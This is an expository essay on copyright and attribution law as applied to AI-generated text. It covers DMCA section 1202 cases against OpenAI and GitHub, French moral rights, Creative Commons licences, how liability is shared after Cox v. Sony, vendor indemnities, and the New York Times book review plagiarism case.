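*The Intercept*, an investigative news site, had brought a similar case in the same court, and Judge Jed Rakoff decided it the other way. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025) summarises his reasoning. The right in section 1202 is fairly new, but Rakoff thought it protects the same incentives to create that justify ordinary copyright, so violating it causes the kind of harm that courts have long recognised in copyright suits. He let the removal claim against OpenAI proceed and dismissed the distribution claim and the claims against Microsoft.

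McMahon's decision soon looked like an exception. In April 2025 Judge Stein ruled that other news publishers could show an injury. He held that the *Daily News* plaintiffs and the Center for Investigative Reporting had stated removal claims against OpenAI, but that the *New York Times* had not (Southern District of New York, 2025). Raw Story then asked Stein to reconsider the dismissal of its case, pointing out that every other group of plaintiffs in the combined cases had survived the same challenge. He refused in June 2025, and the two publishers appealed.

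### The Second Circuit revives *Raw Story*

Three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, heard the appeal (No. 25-1756) in March 2026. One was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer couldn't say whether the company had duplicated the articles while removing the details, as Keller (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*.

That question decided the appeal. On December 4, 2026, the court revived the case by two votes to one. Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the majority, found it plausible that the removal process itself involved making unauthorised copies of the articles, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*. Raw Story (2026) identifies that process as text extraction. A program can't extract an article from a web page without copying it, and courts have recognised unauthorised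 copying as a harm for centuries.

The publishers had also argued that losing the details was an injury in itself. The majority left that question "for another day", so the decision lets the publishers sue over missing credit because they suffered a different harm, the copying. Rakoff went further and treated the violation of the right itself as the injury, but his opinion is only a trial judge's view.

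Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm even if the details had stayed attached. If OpenAI had copied every article with its byline intact, it would have made the same number of copies and paid no more for them.

Jacobs seems right about causation. An injury that would have happened even if OpenAI had kept the bylines is a strange basis for a claim about removing them, and the dissent fits McMahon's suspicion that the case is really about payment. The majority's view is easier to defend if removal and copying were a single act. The publishers would then be complaining about an act that also copied their work, and a court could decide later whether they can recover for it. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

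The appeals court ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint, but the publishers still have to prove both mental states. *The Intercept*'s case is further along, since it is one of five covered by OpenAI's pending request for summary judgment, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

### *Doe v. GitHub* and identical copies

Programmers brought claims under section 1202 before the news publishers did. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where people store and share code. Much of that code comes with an open-source licence that lets anyone reuse it if they keep the author's name and copyright notice. OpenAI and GitHub trained two coding tools, Codex and Copilot, on code from the site. Anonymous programmers sued both companies and Microsoft, complaining that the tools sometimes reproduced their code without the names and notices.

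The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers hadn't shown a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. He was applying the identicality requirement, which Sinatra (2024) defines in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*: the work without the details must be identical to the original.

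Section 1202 does not use the word "identical", and a strict version of the rule would let a copier escape by changing one line. But without some limit, every parody, translation or loosely similar program that lacked the original's copyright notice could lead to a claim for at least $2,500. In a brief to the appeals court, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) argued for a limit, saying that the section applies when someone removes details from an existing work, not when a new work never had them.

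The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against the programmers on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) found that they could sue because they faced a substantial enough risk of injury. But he held that Copilot doesn't remove anything from a copy of their code when it writes new code, because it creates new works that never contained the details.

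A programmer must therefore show that someone removed the details from an existing copy, not just that a later work resembles the original and lacks its notice. But CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that the court accepted similarity as circumstantial evidence of removal. This approach is more sensible than a strict test of identical copies, because a copier can't avoid liability by changing a comma. It is harder to apply to memorized text. The complaint included "essentially verbatim" copies of the programmers' code, and it seems odd to call an almost exact copy a new work just because a model generated it one token at a time.

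CCIA, a technology industry group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, overstates the ruling when it says it "saves AI training". The programmers also tried to argue that the companies removed the details while preparing the training text, but the court refused to consider this because it was raised too late. Raw Story makes the same argument in New York. The two appeals courts therefore don't directly contradict each other, since one ruled on missing credit in outputs and the other on the removal of credit before training.

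### Authors' rights outside the United States

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has protected authors' credit since 1928. Its Article 6*bis* gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work and to object to changes that would harm their reputation. Authors keep these "moral rights" even after they sell the copyright.

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without creating a general right for authors to be named. Congress thought that existing laws, including the Lanham Act, already protected authors enough. The *Dastar* decision later removed much of the Lanham Act's protection.

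France protects moral rights more strongly than most countries. Its Intellectual Property Code gives authors a right to respect for their name, their authorship and their work. The right never expires and authors can't sell it. A French novelist whose publisher leaves her name off the cover can go to court even if she has sold the publisher every right to print the book.

The French courts have applied moral rights to American work too. When a French television channel wanted to show a colourised version of John Huston's black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*, Huston's heirs and the film's co-writer, Ben Maddow, objected. The American company Turner owned the copyright and had approved the colouring, but in 1991 France's highest civil court held that Huston and Maddow still had moral rights in France. The case was about changes to the film, but the same article of the Code also protects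 authorship. An American author might therefore have a claim to credit in France that would fail in the United States.

Moral rights have gaps in other countries. British law excludes articles written for newspapers and magazines, so it would not protect the *Ellerby Gazette* reporter. Germany gives authors a right to recognition of their authorship, but nobody has yet used it to win a case over uncredited machine text. The Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in 2025, but it rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters' personality rights by crediting them with altered lyrics.

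In the United States, the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 gives a few artists a right to be named. It covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs taken for exhibition, but only if the work is a single original or part of a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. It excludes books, newspapers, magazines and electronic publications, so it doesn't protect writers. Scalia relied on the act in *Dastar*, reasoning that Congress would not have needed such careful limits if trademark law already required credit for everything.

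### Licences that require credit

Writers can also ask for credit through a licence. Wikipedia's contributors, for example, publish under a standard Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a text if they name its source and share adaptations under the same terms.

US courts enforce licence terms that require credit. Robert Jacobsen led a group that wrote free software for model railways. A competitor copied some of the files but left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that credit was a condition of the permission to copy. Anyone who ignored that condition was copying without permission, and could be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract.

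This is the nearest thing American writers have to an enforceable right to credit, but it binds only people who need the licence. Anyone may state a fact from Wikipedia without naming Wikipedia, because nobody needs permission to use a fact. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the licence to train a model and can ignore its terms. Creative Commons includes this exception in its licences.

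A contract could require credit for things that copyright doesn't cover. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* still have two claims for breach of contract, which the DMCA ruling didn't affect. To win those claims, they must show that the companies agreed to the licences by using the code.

### Can any of this reach a paraphrase?

Suppose that, in the three chatbot answers about Ellerby Bridge, the chatbot fetched the *Gazette*'s article and credited nobody. The table shows whether each law or agreement would give the newspaper or its reporter a claim over the missing credit. For the French row, assume that the *Gazette* is French, and for the Creative Commons row, that it published under a licence requiring credit.

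| Basis for the claim | Nearly verbatim | Close paraphrase | Same facts in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trademark law | No | No | No |
| Section 1202(b), for the output | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| French right to be named | Yes | Probably | No |
| Creative Commons licence | Yes, unless fair use applies | Probably, unless fair use applies | No |
| Contract with the developer | If it says so | If it says so | If it says so |

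Section 1202 might cover the nearly verbatim answer because the chatbot's software had a copy of the article with its byline, and the answer is close enough to the article to suggest that the byline was removed. The close paraphrase looks more like the new works in *Doe v. GitHub*. A publisher could still win a claim that the byline was removed from a training copy, even if the model only paraphrased the article, since that claim doesn't depend on resemblance between the article and the output. The publisher would get money for the removal, but winning that claim alone wouldn't entitle it to credit in the paraphrases.

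The French right and the licence both cover only protected expression. They apply to a paraphrase that keeps enough of the reporter's wording or arrangement, but not to one that keeps only her discovery. The same limit applies to a scholar whose method reappears under new names, as in the "resonance graph" proposal.

Only a contract can reliably require credit for facts and ideas, and some publishers have negotiated such contracts. In December 2023 OpenAI agreed with Axel Springer, the German company that owns *Politico* and *Bild*, that ChatGPT would give attribution and links when it summarised the publisher's articles. The agreement covers paraphrase, which is most of what a chatbot does with the news. But a developer has little reason to sign such an agreement with a local newspaper or an individual historian, and a link to the publisher doesn't necessarily tell readers who wrote the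 article.

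## Who is responsible for generated text

Suppose a small company sells a tool for writing newsletters that runs on a large developer's model and can fetch web pages. A freelance writer asks the tool for an item about Ellerby Bridge, and it returns the *Gazette*'s paragraph almost word for word without naming the newspaper. She submits the paragraph under her own name, and a regional magazine prints it.

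The *Gazette* could plausibly sue all four parties, subject to fair use, but norms against plagiarism mostly affect the last two.

| Party | What it did | Copyright | Plagiarism norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ran the model that generated the paragraph | Liable if a court finds that it made the copy | No profession or school can punish it |
| Deployer | Fetched the article and delivered the answer | Liable on the same condition, with a stronger case against it because its software copied the page | Customers may complain or leave |
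| Freelancer | Submitted the paragraph as her own | Probably liable | Answerable, and may lose work |
| Magazine | Printed and sold it | Probably liable | Expected to publish a correction |

The freelancer knows less than the deployer about where the paragraph came from, but she is exposed to both kinds of trouble.

### The writer who never saw the original

Copyright infringement in the US doesn't require an intent to copy. The freelancer has never read the *Gazette*, which would help her if she had written the paragraph herself. But she copied it from a tool that took the words from the newspaper's page, and indirect copying still counts as copying.

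Courts have held people liable for copying from memory without realising it. In 1924 Judge Learned Hand found that the composer Jerome Kern had infringed a popular song by reusing its repeated accompaniment figure, probably unconsciously. George Harrison lost a case in 1976 because "My Sweet Lord" closely resembled the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", which the judge thought Harrison had copied subconsciously. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a $5.4 million verdict against the singer Michael Bolton and others over an Isley Brothers song that Bolton could have heard on the radio as a teenager.

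These cases show that an honest denial isn't enough, but they don't fit the freelancer exactly. Harrison had heard the earlier song, while the freelancer has no memory of the article, conscious or otherwise. In a closer case from 1944, Hearst had printed a magazine story about the nurse Clara Barton without knowing that its author had taken material from an unpublished screenplay. The federal appeals court in New York still held Hearst liable. The freelancer and her magazine are both in Hearst's position, because each trusted a supplier that had copied.

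Her defence would be stronger if the tool hadn't fetched the page and nobody could show that the model was trained on it. The *Gazette* has to prove copying, and the best evidence would be in the developer's records. Not having seen the article herself is therefore a weak defence if the tool fetched it or the model was trained on it, though it is reasonable if the resemblance could be a coincidence.

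### What one article could cost

The *Gazette* can't sue until the U.S. Copyright Office has registered the article or refused to. To claim fixed damages, known as statutory damages, the newspaper must also have registered it before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. The possible awards for the one article are these:

| Situation | Award |
|---|---|
| The *Gazette* registered too late | Its provable loss, plus any profit the infringer made from the copying |
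| Registered in time, and the infringer had no reason to suspect copying | As little as $200 |
| Registered in time, ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 |
| Registered in time, wilful infringement | Up to $150,000 |

Statutory damages are per work, so the number of copies the magazine printed makes no difference. If the freelancer and the magazine are jointly liable, the *Gazette* gets one award and can collect it from either. The court may add legal fees, which can easily exceed the award.

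The late-registration row may be the most realistic for a local newspaper. If the *Gazette* would have charged $100 to reprint 60 words, its loss is about $100, so few lawyers would take the case. The *Gazette* could use the Copyright Claims Board, a federal small-claims tribunal that can award up to $7,500 for a work registered late, but the defendant may refuse to take part.

The freelancer might not qualify for the $200 minimum. Courts give no weight to a claim of innocence if the defendant had access to a published copy with a copyright notice. If the *Gazette* printed a notice, her tool had access to such a copy, but she didn't. Courts can also treat reckless disregard as wilful, so a writer who ignored a visible link to the article would be taking a much larger risk.

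Registration also matters in the large cases. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the publishers' articles in its October 2026 brief, and opposes counting damages article by article.

### Does the company or the user make the copy?

Someone who makes an infringing copy is a direct infringer. US courts generally require volitional conduct, meaning some deliberate act that causes the copying. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets people use its photocopiers, and said both differ from a business whose employee makes copies on request.

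An AI company can argue that its user makes the copy, as a customer does at a photocopier. This argument is fairly strong when the user types "give me the full text of this article", but weak when the user is the freelancer, who asked about a bridge and did not know that the answer would contain the *Gazette*'s wording. A photocopier customer chooses the page to copy, whereas here the deployer's software selected the text and the model determined how much of its wording remained. The Munich court used similar reasoning when it held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics.

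*The New York Times* treats OpenAI as the direct infringer. *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) explains that the newspaper accused users only "in the alternative", in case the court decided that users had made the copies. The newspaper would then have argued that OpenAI and Microsoft were liable for contributory infringement, meaning that they had helped users infringe.

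In April 2025 Judge Stein found that claim plausible, partly because the *Times* had supplied more than 100 pages of examples, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports. The claim failed a year later because of a case about internet piracy.

### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million American subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices that someone had used its connections to infringe copyright. Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury held Cox liable for its subscribers' copying of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion.

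The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result, and six of them joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A company that provides a service is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can show this intent in two ways:

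- The company actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did by promoting its software for that purpose.
- The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. (Sony's own Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully record television programmes to watch later.)

Until then, courts in New York had also held a company liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas wrote that knowledge alone isn't enough.

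Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought Cox should win because it hadn't meant to help anyone infringe, but she objected to limiting copyright owners to two ways of holding a provider liable. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability even to a customer who says another company cut him off for years of piracy.

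Copyright owners will rarely succeed by arguing that a chatbot is designed for infringement, because chatbots have obvious lawful uses. Deployers could still be liable for encouraging infringement. For example, a start-up that advertised its tool as a way to read paywalled newspapers for free would expose itself to a lawsuit.

In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI soon responded by asking Stein to dismiss the claims based on users' infringement, and the publishers agreed to drop them. The *Times* asked to replace them with a claim that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's own infringement and supplied OpenAI with tools tailored for it. Stein refused, in orders quoted in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. He permanently dismissed the *Times*'s claims about users but left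 Ziff Davis free to try again over some newer models. Ziff Davis also gave up its active claim that false credit had weakened its trademarks.

After *Cox*, it matters far more whether the company or the user makes the copy. Before the decision, a company that persuaded a court to blame the user could still be liable if it knew about the infringement. Now the company might not be liable at all, while the user remains liable. That gives copyright owners a strong reason to argue that the company itself makes the copy, as the *Times* already does.

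A company can also be vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The appeals court rejected that claim against Cox for lack of a direct profit, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. A chatbot company has much more control than an internet provider, since it can read and filter each answer. But a user who pays a flat monthly fee pays the same whether or not an answer infringes, so the claim may again fail for lack of a direct profit.

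### Did the *Times* provoke the copying?

In its February 2024 brief asking the court to dismiss the *New York Times* lawsuit, OpenAI said the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. According to the brief, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), that person needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the newspaper's examples and used deceptive prompts that exploited a bug and broke OpenAI's terms of use.

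The *Times* replied that it had needed to enter only the opening words or sentences of its articles to get the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The *Times* also accused OpenAI of treating the detection of a theft as wrongdoing.

Both accounts could be accurate. A prompt can be short and simple even if ordinary readers hardly ever type it. If the *Times* made thousands of attempts, its examples are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, and that frequency matters for fair use and for the harm to the newspaper's market. Even then, the examples are good evidence that the model had memorized the articles.

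Records of ordinary use are better evidence of how often models copy text. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI says that both its expert and the publishers' experts found very low rates of verbatim copying.

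Even a very low rate of copying doesn't protect the person who publishes one of the copies. The freelancer did nothing to provoke the copying, and the *Gazette* has the same claim against her whether the tool copies one article a day or one a year.

### What the companies promise their customers

A contract can determine who ultimately pays if the *Gazette* sues, though it can't prevent the lawsuit. It can do this through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages.

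| Company | Who owns the output | Customers it promises to protect | Exclusions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user | API and Enterprise customers | The customer should have known, ignored citations or filters, changed the text, or had no right to the input |
| Anthropic | The user | Commercial customers | Claims over the customer's prompts, prohibited uses, or wilful misconduct |
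| Google | Google doesn't claim it | Business customers | The customer infringed deliberately or bypassed filters |
| Microsoft | Microsoft doesn't claim it | Commercial customers | The customer infringed deliberately or turned off required safeguards |

Owning generated text gives the user limited rights. OpenAI and Anthropic each transfer to the user whatever rights they have in the output, "if any". If the output reproduces sentences from the *Gazette*, neither company can transfer the *Gazette*'s rights in them. US copyright also doesn't protect text that has no human author.

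People who use the consumer versions get little protection. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make users responsible for their output and don't guarantee that it is non-infringing. They limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the last twelve months' payments, whichever is more. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, less than a third of the usual minimum award for one article. A business that uses the consumer service also agrees to indemnify OpenAI.

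The same terms contain something like a plagiarism rule: users may not present output as human-written when it isn't.

Some business customers get more protection. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, OpenAI promises to cover claims that a customer's use of output infringes someone's rights. The promise applies to companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API and to organisations on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. It doesn't include the Business plan, which the terms list separately.

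Anthropic's indemnity covers outputs, authorised use of its services and its training data, according to ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Google and Microsoft among the other companies offering such protection and notes that it generally doesn't extend to users of free versions.

The exclusions could easily defeat a claim over the bridge paragraph. If the newsletter company built its tool on OpenAI's API, OpenAI could argue that the company had no right to use the *Gazette*'s article as input, because it fed the article into the model without permission. OpenAI could also point out that the company combined the output with its own product, as nearly every API customer does. OpenAI makes its promise only to its own customer, so the freelancer and the magazine would have to rely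 on whatever the newsletter company had promised them.

The exclusion for modified text may discourage the careful editing that professional norms require, since an editor who improves a generated paragraph before printing it may put the indemnity at risk. The exclusion for ignored citations is more sensible, because it gives customers a financial reason to open the links.

### What editors and universities require

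The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors must disclose their use of AI and review what it produces. They should also be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in text the AI wrote.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on misconduct, said in a 2023 statement that authors are fully responsible for their manuscript, including any part that an AI tool produced. The Associated Press told its journalists that year to treat a chatbot's output as unvetted source material, so reporters have to check it.

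The University of Oxford goes further by counting unacknowledged use of AI-generated material as plagiarism unless the university has authorised that use for the assessment. This rule fits Posner's view that plagiarism is wrong because it deceives the reader.

These rules put responsibility on the person whose name is on the text. That is understandable, because an editor can question an author and a university can discipline a student, but neither can hold a model accountable. However, the ICMJE asks for an assurance that authors often can't honestly give, because they usually can't trace the source of text that came from a model's weights. The rule makes more sense as a duty to search carefully for copied text than as a guarantee that there is none.

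Penalties often depend on whether the writer was at fault. Oxford treats plagiarism as a disciplinary offence when it is intentional or reckless, and the US rules on federally funded research also require fault. Writers without a permanent job have no such protection.

### The *Watching Over Her* review

On January 6, 2026, *The New York Times* published a review by Alex Preston, a British author and freelance journalist, of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. In March, a reader told the newspaper that Preston's review resembled Christobel Kent's review of the same book, which *The Guardian* had published the previous August.

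Some of the wording was nearly identical. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes *The Guardian*'s comparison. The only change to Kent's "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" was an added comma, and her "song of love to a country of contradictions" became a "love song to a country of contradictions".

Preston admitted using an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer*, the tool had taken the passages from the web, apparently without his knowledge. The *Times* added a note to the review saying that Preston had failed to "identify and remove" the *Guardian* material, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times reportedly published book review of Watching Over Her* (2026). The newspaper then stopped working with him. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* reports that a spokesperson called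 his reliance on AI and use of unattributed work "a serious violation" of the newspaper's standards.

The *Times* didn't need to show that Preston meant to copy Kent or that he had infringed copyright. A few borrowed phrases might not be enough for infringement. If they were, *The Guardian* could have sued both Preston and the *Times*, which had published them. Under the norms against plagiarism, the *Times* judged the case itself, and Preston bore most of the penalty.

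He is still responsible, because the opinion of the novel he put his name to was partly someone else's. But his tool had access to the *Guardian* page and could have shown him the link beside each borrowed phrase. None of these accounts mentions any penalty for the company that made the tool.

### Should the cheapest tracer pay?

Copyright owners can sue several of the parties involved in an infringing text, though *Cox* has made it harder to hold liable those who only supplied the tool. Plagiarism norms mostly hold only the named author responsible. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested another way to divide such burdens in a 1970 book about accidents, arguing that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

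When a tool fetches a page, the company running the tool is clearly better placed than the user to identify the source. Its software already has the address and can display it with almost no effort, while a user who sees only the finished paragraph might search for an hour. A company that hides the source should therefore bear more of the blame than a freelancer who relied on the tool.

Users can't easily check whether a model has reproduced text from its training data when only the developer can search that data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, released a tool in 2025 that finds exact matches between an answer and trillions of training tokens within seconds. Other developers could offer a similar tool without publishing their data. However, a matching passage may not be the one the model learned from.

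Developers don't know which answers people will publish, so they would have to check every chat to catch copied text. OpenAI's expert reported about one verbatim output in 830,000 chats. At that rate, checking every chat for one cent each would cost about $8,300 per copy found. At a hundredth of a cent each, it would cost $83. A user who checks only the two or three paragraphs they plan to publish avoids nearly all of that expense. The cheapest arrangement is probably for the developer to supply the search and the user to run it before publishing.

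If the developer offers no way to search for copied text, it seems unfair to leave the whole cost with the user. Making the developer pay would encourage it to build a search tool, and it can spread the cost over millions of customers. But a developer facing such claims might block lawful quotations to be safe.

When generated text borrows a historian's argument but puts it in new words, a search for matching text won't find it, and the person most likely to recognise it is another historian. It is fair to expect a specialist publishing in her own field to know its main works, but not a student writing a first essay on the subject.
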